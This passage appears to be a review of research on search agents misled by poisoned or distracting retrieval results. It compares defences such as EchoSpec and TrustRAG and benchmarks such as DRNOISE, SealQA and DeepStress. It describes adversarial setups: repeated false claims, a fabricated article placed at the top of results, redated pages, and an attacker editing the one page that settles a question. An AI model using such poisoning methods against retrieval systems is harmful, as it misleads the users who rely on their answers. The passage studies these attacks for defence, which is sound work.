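| No defense | 41.9 | 57.2 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Removing near-duplicates | 41.3 | 55.9 | 63.0 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| TrustRAG | 35.4 | 41.7 | 22.8 | 11.4 | 9.4 |
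| MADAM-RAG | 7.4 | 40.6 | 48.4 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| EchoSpec | 14.3 | 23.9 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | 13.8 | 19.4 | 12.8 | 29.4 | 19.0 |

With eight copies, TrustRAG alone produced less deference than EchoSpec, but also far fewer correct answers, because filtering out false passages does not supply the missing evidence. On the Flannery question, TrustRAG removed the copies, which left nothing about when Hearst entered publishing, and the model abstained. TrustRAG was also much less effective with three copies than with eight, perhaps because a few paraphrases form a less obvious group. It can discard good evidence too. When the extra passages paraphrased the gold passage, TrustRAG lowered the untrained model's accuracy by about two points on one test set and five on the other.

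MADAM-RAG, from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), assigns a separate agent to each document and has the agents debate. Its low deference to a single copy is misleading because it abstained on 76% of questions even on the original collection.

Combining the two approaches gave the best results. EchoSpec with TrustRAG deferred on only 12.8% of questions and answered 19.0% correctly. Another combination removed passages with very similar meanings before choosing the top three. It left deference at 28.7% but raised the share of questions where the agent found the gold passage to 36.2%, because fewer copies took up places in the results.

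Filters depend on recognising a copy, which is difficult when a language model has reworded it. The text-matching filter that Metales and colleagues tested caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the rewrites by three language models. They therefore compared the names, numbers and quotations in each pair of articles, because rewrites usually keep these details. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. They also tested phi4 on real articles with inserted claims. When it was given only one report from each group of copies, the share of false claims it accepted fell from 57–67% to 14% for rewrites, and to 34% when the rewriter added invented details. But the method recognised only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details.

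### How far the training transferred

Yang and colleagues trained EchoSpec with one neural retriever and tested it, without further training, with two other retrievers. With eight copies of a false claim, the 7B agent deferred to the claim on 29.4% of questions using BGE, another neural retriever, and on 25.1% using BM25, which matches keywords. Search-R1 deferred on 72.2% with BGE and 64.1% with BM25. The agent's resistance to repeated claims was therefore not specific to the retriever used in training.

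The 7B agent resisted false claims less well when a different model wrote them. Qwen3 32B wrote the false claims for training and for one test set, and Phi-4 wrote them for the other. The agent deferred on 19.0% of questions with Qwen3's claims and 38.8% with Phi-4's, while the untrained model deferred at similar rates on both (57.1% and 60.5%). Most of the agent's increase came from questions for which it never found the gold passage. On those questions, it abstained about half as often with Phi-4's claims as with Qwen3's, and its deferral rate was 57.0% rather than 31.9%. It seems to have learned partly to distrust the phrasing it saw in training, despite the matched true claims. The average of 28.9% therefore combines same-type noise with a milder form of new-type noise, and 38.8% is the better guide to copies written by an unfamiliar model.

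Allowing more searches or more results per search did not solve the problem. With eight searches instead of four, the 7B agent deferred on 29.8% of questions. With five results per search instead of three, it found the gold passage more often (34.8%) and answered 20.2% correctly, but deference stayed at 29.1%.

All of these tests used Wikipedia and short claims with no supporting evidence. Yang and colleagues did not test live web pages, where rankings change and people try to manipulate them, or other kinds of misleading document, such as near-duplicates for the wrong year or fragmented answers. They also did not test false pages that invent their own evidence, which an agent trained to distrust unsupported claims might well accept.

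The training also treats the gold passage as completely authoritative. In the Rewrite version, the correct output is whatever the edited passage states. EchoSpec's 7B agent gave the altered answer for 13.5% and 16.9% of questions in the two test sets, compared with 7.9% and 10.2% for the untrained model. This behavior is useful when a source has been updated, but it would also help an attacker, who could change the one page that settles a question and would not need any copies.

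## Independent tests of search agents on misleading evidence

Yang and colleagues built both the training data and the tests for EchoSpec, and most of the other teams did the same for their own methods. Other researchers have built separate tests, using material that ranges from invented websites to live search results. None of the five described here includes RAGShaper, ZeroSearch or EchoSpec. These tests therefore provide little direct evidence about distractor training, but they show which documents still mislead models and how well synthetic distractors stand in for real ones. The tested models date from 2024 to 2026, and newer ones have since replaced the best of them.

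### One false article at the top of the results

In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) used a language model to write four fictional webs, each with about 20 sites, such as news outlets, blogs and research groups. They made 43% of the sites unreliable. They discarded any question that a strong model could answer without searching, which left 587. An agent had up to 100 rounds to run searches, which returned ten results each, and open articles. In the adversarial version, the software put one false article at the top of the results of the agent's first search and changed nothing else.

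One question is about the maximum penalty for deploying an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets under a fictional 2026 law. At least four articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million and cites an invented compliance review. Unlike RbFT's rewritten documents, it also mentions the true answer, which it dismisses as a common mistake.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary search (%) | Accuracy, false article on top (%) | Tool calls, ordinary search | Tool calls, false article on top |
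|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Two smaller models hardly ever searched and got almost everything wrong in both versions.

The agents searched about as much with the false article as without it, although their prompt told them to be skeptical and to compare sources. Searching and then opening an article takes two calls, but GPT-4o averaged only about one. It must often have answered from titles and snippets, so its result shows little about how it weighs documents. GPT-5's result is more informative because, on the question about the penalty, it sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

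The models' stated confidence also stayed high when their answers were wrong. In one run on the same question, GPT-4o read only the false article and reported 90% confidence in its answer.

People answered 98% of a sample of 50 questions correctly in the ordinary version and 93% in the adversarial one, so the questions were solvable. The 93% may be too high, because each question appeared in both versions and a person who saw both could have remembered the answer.

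Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat the top result as the most reliable. But the researchers never placed the false article lower in the results, so its persuasive text may have mattered more than its position.

### Varying trust, relevance and truth separately

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, replaced the search engine with a language model, Gemma 4 31B, which wrote one short document for each query. They controlled whether the source looked trustworthy, whether the document was relevant and whether it was true. They varied these properties one at a time, setting the share of documents that met it to 0, 50 or 100% and keeping the other two at 100%.

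One study tested twelve systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions that require persistent searching. Some were agents trained by reinforcement learning, including Search-R1 and AutoRefine, but none was trained with the methods that deliberately add misleading documents.

The table gives percentages for seven of the systems, averaged over the three properties. "Degraded" means every document was bad in one respect. The last two columns are derived from the study's reliability score, which gives an agent full credit in the degraded condition if it abstains or uses up its 100 searches.

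| System | Correct, good documents | Correct, degraded | Abstained or ran out of searches, degraded | Wrong or unusable answer, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 71 | 41 | 49 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63 | 27 | 69 | 4 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 83 | 41 | 43 | 16 |
| SpiqaDR 3B | 61 | 24 | 24 | 52 |
| Search-R1 7B | 80 | 35 | 2 | 63 |
| AutoRefine 3B | 67 | 28 | 0 | 72 |
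| DR-Tulu 8B | 59 | 21 | 9 | 70 |

The GPT-5 models usually withheld an answer when they could not find a correct one, while Search-R1 and AutoRefine almost never did. EchoSpec's tests had shown the same weakness in Search-R1.

The averages combine three properties whose effects differed widely. Making every source look untrustworthy had almost no effect on Search-R1, which stayed between 78% and 80% correct. GPT-5-mini at high effort used up its searches on 62.7% of questions, compared with 32.0% when the sources looked sound. Search-R1's insensitivity to how sources looked was an advantage in this test because the untrustworthy-looking documents were accurate, but it would be a risk on the real web.

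Irrelevant documents did much more damage, raising Search-R1's rate of wrong answers from 19.5% to 79.2%. False documents were even harder for some agents to reject. DR-Tulu answered 59.1% of questions wrongly when every document was false, compared with 33.8% when every document was irrelevant.

Even when every document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, presumably from memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, every system scored close to zero. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that anyone testing search agents on HotpotQA should also measure what the agents can answer with no documents. RbFT, RAFT and EchoSpec all used HotpotQA questions.

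To find out whether agents noticed the bad documents, the researchers had a language model check 15,400 sampled reasoning steps for any expressed concern. Search-R1 and AutoRefine almost never expressed any. SpiqaDR, an agent for searching scientific papers, pointed out irrelevance in nearly 80% of steps on BrowseComp-Plus and nearly all steps on HotpotQA when every document was irrelevant. Yet it abstained on only 38.0% of those questions and answered 52.2% wrongly.

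Some agents did change how they searched. When results were irrelevant, GPT-5-nano put exact phrases in quotation marks in about half of its queries, up from 30%. When sources looked untrustworthy, the GPT-5 models and DR-Tulu more often named a particular source or site. RAGShaper's trajectories are meant to teach such habits, but these agents showed them without distractor training.

### One direct claim against a chain of records

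RAGShaper's false shortcuts can lead an agent to skip the middle of a chain of facts. *DRNOISE* (2026) runs a similar test with 100 questions about invented business records. One question asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on March 31, 2024, and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document names the supplier, so an agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery records to identify Brindle Components. A second set of records leads to the same answer.

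The noisy version adds one document, a short trade review naming Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions. The records contradict this claim. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs. Deference is defined as in EchoSpec.

| Model | Correct, no false document | Correct, one false document | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
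| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

These are general models that the researchers ran as search agents, and none had special training against distractors.

A single false passage did less harm in EchoSpec's test than in *DRNOISE*, with the untrained 7B model deferring to it on 41.9% of questions. This is probably because the true answer was easier to find in EchoSpec, where one gold passage stated it, whereas no true document in *DRNOISE* did. Replacing one set of records in *DRNOISE* with a report that stated the true answer reduced GPT-5.4's deference from 84.0% to 35.8%.

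GPT-5.4 also searched less when the false document was present, making an average of 4.5 searches with it and 7.1 without it. Every run with the false document retrieved at least one true record, but only 16% retrieved a complete set, compared with 45% of runs without it. When the researchers put all the records and the false document in the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. These must include at least 59 of the 68 questions on which it had deferred as an agent, so it could usually weigh the evidence once it had all of it. Stopping too early was one problem, but in two of three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after its searches had returned records that refuted it.

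A simple model in the paper shows why long chains could be especially vulnerable to early stopping. Suppose an agent has read the false claim and needs m more searches to find evidence against it. Before each one, it has a probability s of stopping and accepting the claim. If it always answers correctly after finding the evidence, the probability that it ends up with the false answer is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

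With s = 0.3, the agent is wrong 30% of the time if it needs one more search and about 66% of the time if it needs three. A larger search budget doesn't help an agent that has already stopped searching. The researchers did not measure s for any real agent, and the formula assumes that every search makes progress.

Instructions can make an agent more careful. A general reminder to check the answer against the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 correct answers out of 100. A prompt warning that some summaries state an answer directly, and that the underlying records take priority, raised it to 67. Because this second prompt describes the trap, it tests the model's ability and is not a realistic defence. The result suggests that GPT-5.4 was able to check the evidence but did not do so habitually. Training on false shortcuts might teach that habit, but nobody has shown this with these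 questions.

The researchers also rewrote the trade review as a hedged, anonymous forum post, which resembles RAGShaper's category of opinion-framed falsehoods. GPT-5.4 still deferred to the post on 54.3% of questions, down from 84.0% with the original review. Presenting the claim as an official audit report made almost no difference (82.7%).

The other result comes from ten questions that require a total cost spread over several ledgers. In a single run with no false document, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered nine of these correctly, MiMo v2.5 five, DeepSeek V4 Flash three and GPT-5.4 none. Ten questions are too few for a ranking, but these agents could evidently fail on scattered evidence even without a false document.

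### Questions that real searches answer badly

The tests so far use invented evidence so that they can control it. For *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), six researchers instead spent eight months writing questions for which ordinary Google results are unhelpful or contradictory. Answering them might require telling similar events apart, following a fact as it changes or correcting a false assumption.

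The full set, Seal-Hard, has 254 questions. Its subset Seal-0 contains the 111 questions that several models, including GPT-4.1 with browsing, failed in every one of 10 to 15 attempts, so those models score zero on it by design. The table gives accuracy in per cent for GPT-4.1 and some models outside that group.

| Model | Seal-0, no search | Seal-0, search | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, search |
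|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 | 15.3 | 43.2 | 37.8 | 63.8 |

Search results halved DeepSeek-R1's score on Seal-Hard but greatly improved GPT-5's. However, GPT-5 used its built-in search tool, while the researchers pasted Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt. GPT-5 also came out after the questions were public, so it could have seen them in training or found them online.

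RAGShaper used gpt-oss-120b both to write distractors and to demonstrate how to reject them. When Hu and colleagues later ran the model as an agent that wrote its own queries, it answered only 17.2% of 64 fast-changing Seal-Hard questions correctly. RAGShaper filtered out the model's wrong answers, but the demonstrations still came from a model that handles real misleading evidence poorly.

Pham and colleagues labelled each question by whether its search results mixed right and wrong answers or contained no right answer. The reported percentages imply 144 questions in the first group and 110 in the second. OpenAI's o3 answered 34.7% of the first group correctly and 30.0% of the second. GPT-4.1 had a similar gap, and both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

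The original study did not test any models trained on distractors. NoisyInstruct comes closest to an outside test of such training, and its full reward slightly raised the SealQA scores of all three models.

LongSeal uses the same 254 questions but supplies the documents. Each question comes with one gold document and up to 50 real pages that seem relevant but don't help. The pages came from Google searches for the question and for related queries, and some searches covered only material from before 2023. A language model removed any page from which a reader might infer the answer. The four models tested, which included GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Scout, were not very sensitive to the gold document's position, but they often failed to pick it out when there were many unhelpful pages.

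### Outdated, confusable, redated and fabricated pages

Hu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between real and manufactured distractors. They combined the gold documents for each of their 144 questions with about 15 to 20 distractors. Some were real pages that were either outdated or "confusable" (answering a slightly different question). The researchers preferred confusable pages that were newer than the gold document. The rest were manufactured, either "redated" (old text with a new date) or "fabricated" (gold documents with a changed name or value).

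The first mixture contained only outdated pages. The second contained about half outdated pages and half confusable ones. In the third, redated and fabricated pages made up about half of the distractors, and their web addresses were obviously suspicious, such as "totally-real-news.info". The fourth had the same documents as the third, with all addresses hidden. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

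| Documents | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 70.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
| Gold and outdated | 64.6 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| Gold, outdated and confusable | 55.6 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
| All kinds, addresses shown | 43.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 |
| All kinds, addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

Outdated pages alone lowered each model's score by six or seven points. Replacing about half of them with confusable pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by another nine points, but GLM's by only five and Qwen's by only two. Even the nine-point drop is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 16.7 points. Confusable pages are probably more harmful than outdated ones, but the difference depends heavily on the model.

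The manufactured pages did much more harm than either kind of real page. Replacing half the real distractors with manufactured pages lowered scores by a further 12 to 19 points, even though the addresses should have shown that the pages were fake. Hiding the addresses lowered scores by another six to nine points. The researchers always used redated and fabricated pages together, so the results don't show how much of the harm came from false dates and how much from false facts.

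The dates and version numbers in RAGShaper's near-duplicates are wrong only in that they don't match the question, so an agent can reject these documents by reading the label. Outdated and confusable pages are their natural equivalents. A redated page has a false label, so a model that has learned to check the date would reject an outdated page but might accept the same page with a new date.

Models seem to rely on date labels. Swapping the dates of the gold and outdated documents without changing the text lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, a slightly larger drop than outdated pages had originally caused. Training on near-duplicates could strengthen this reliance unless the training data also includes pages with unreliable labels.

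The researchers had the model screen each document before answering, but they did not test a trained defence. Screening raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on the third mixture from 43.1% to 57.6%, but slightly lowered it on the two mixtures of real pages, from 64.6% to 62.5% and from 55.6% to 52.8%. TrustRAG caused a similar drop.

With live search, GPT-5.4's score depended heavily on which search tool it used. On the same 144 questions, it scored 48.6% with no search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool. With two outside tools, Tavily and DuckDuckGo, it scored 41.0% and 36.1%, both lower than with no search. Qwen3.8-27B improved with every tool, but its score with no search was much lower, at 16.7%. The outside tools may have returned more misleading pages or fewer useful ones, or GPT-5.4 may work better with a tool designed for it.

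When GPT-5.4 used its own tool, 88.9% of the failures the researchers reviewed involved a mistake after the evidence should have been available, such as being misled by another page, and 27.8% involved a bad query or a search that missed the evidence. Some failures involved both. In *DRNOISE*, by contrast, the same model had usually retrieved only part of the evidence when it switched to the false answer. It had a complete set of records for only 10 of those 68 questions. The difference makes sense because a page on the real web often states the answer, while the invented records never do.

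### How closely the synthetic kinds resemble real pages

Synthetic distractors are often much easier to recognize as unreliable than real pages would be. One accurate but untrustworthy-looking document in *DeepStress* opens with "OMG" and calls Claude Debussy's use of orchestral color scandalous. A false one describes him as a Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord. People who checked a sample of 50 documents agreed with the intended trustworthiness label 96.4% of the time. An agent that fails this test has a serious problem, but one that passes might still believe a professionally written page with a single wrong date.

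Shah and Ozgur simplified their web in a similar way. They gave every site either a low or a high credibility score because models in their pilot tests could not tell middling sites from the rest. Many real sites are presumably middling.

Benchmarks built from real pages can still contain accidental clues. LongSeal uses real pages, but it is one of two benchmarks on which Hu and colleagues found that a model could succeed by always choosing the newest page.

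Near-duplicates, one of RAGShaper's four types, have the clearest counterpart in these real-page tests. About 58% of SealQA's questions involve telling similar people, things or events apart, 14% involve following changes over time, and 4% rest on a false premise. A question can belong to more than one group. People wrote these questions to defeat search engines, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary searches go wrong in each way. Cuconasu and colleagues counted highly distracting passages for questions closer to ordinary searches, but did not separate outdated passages from confusable or false ones.
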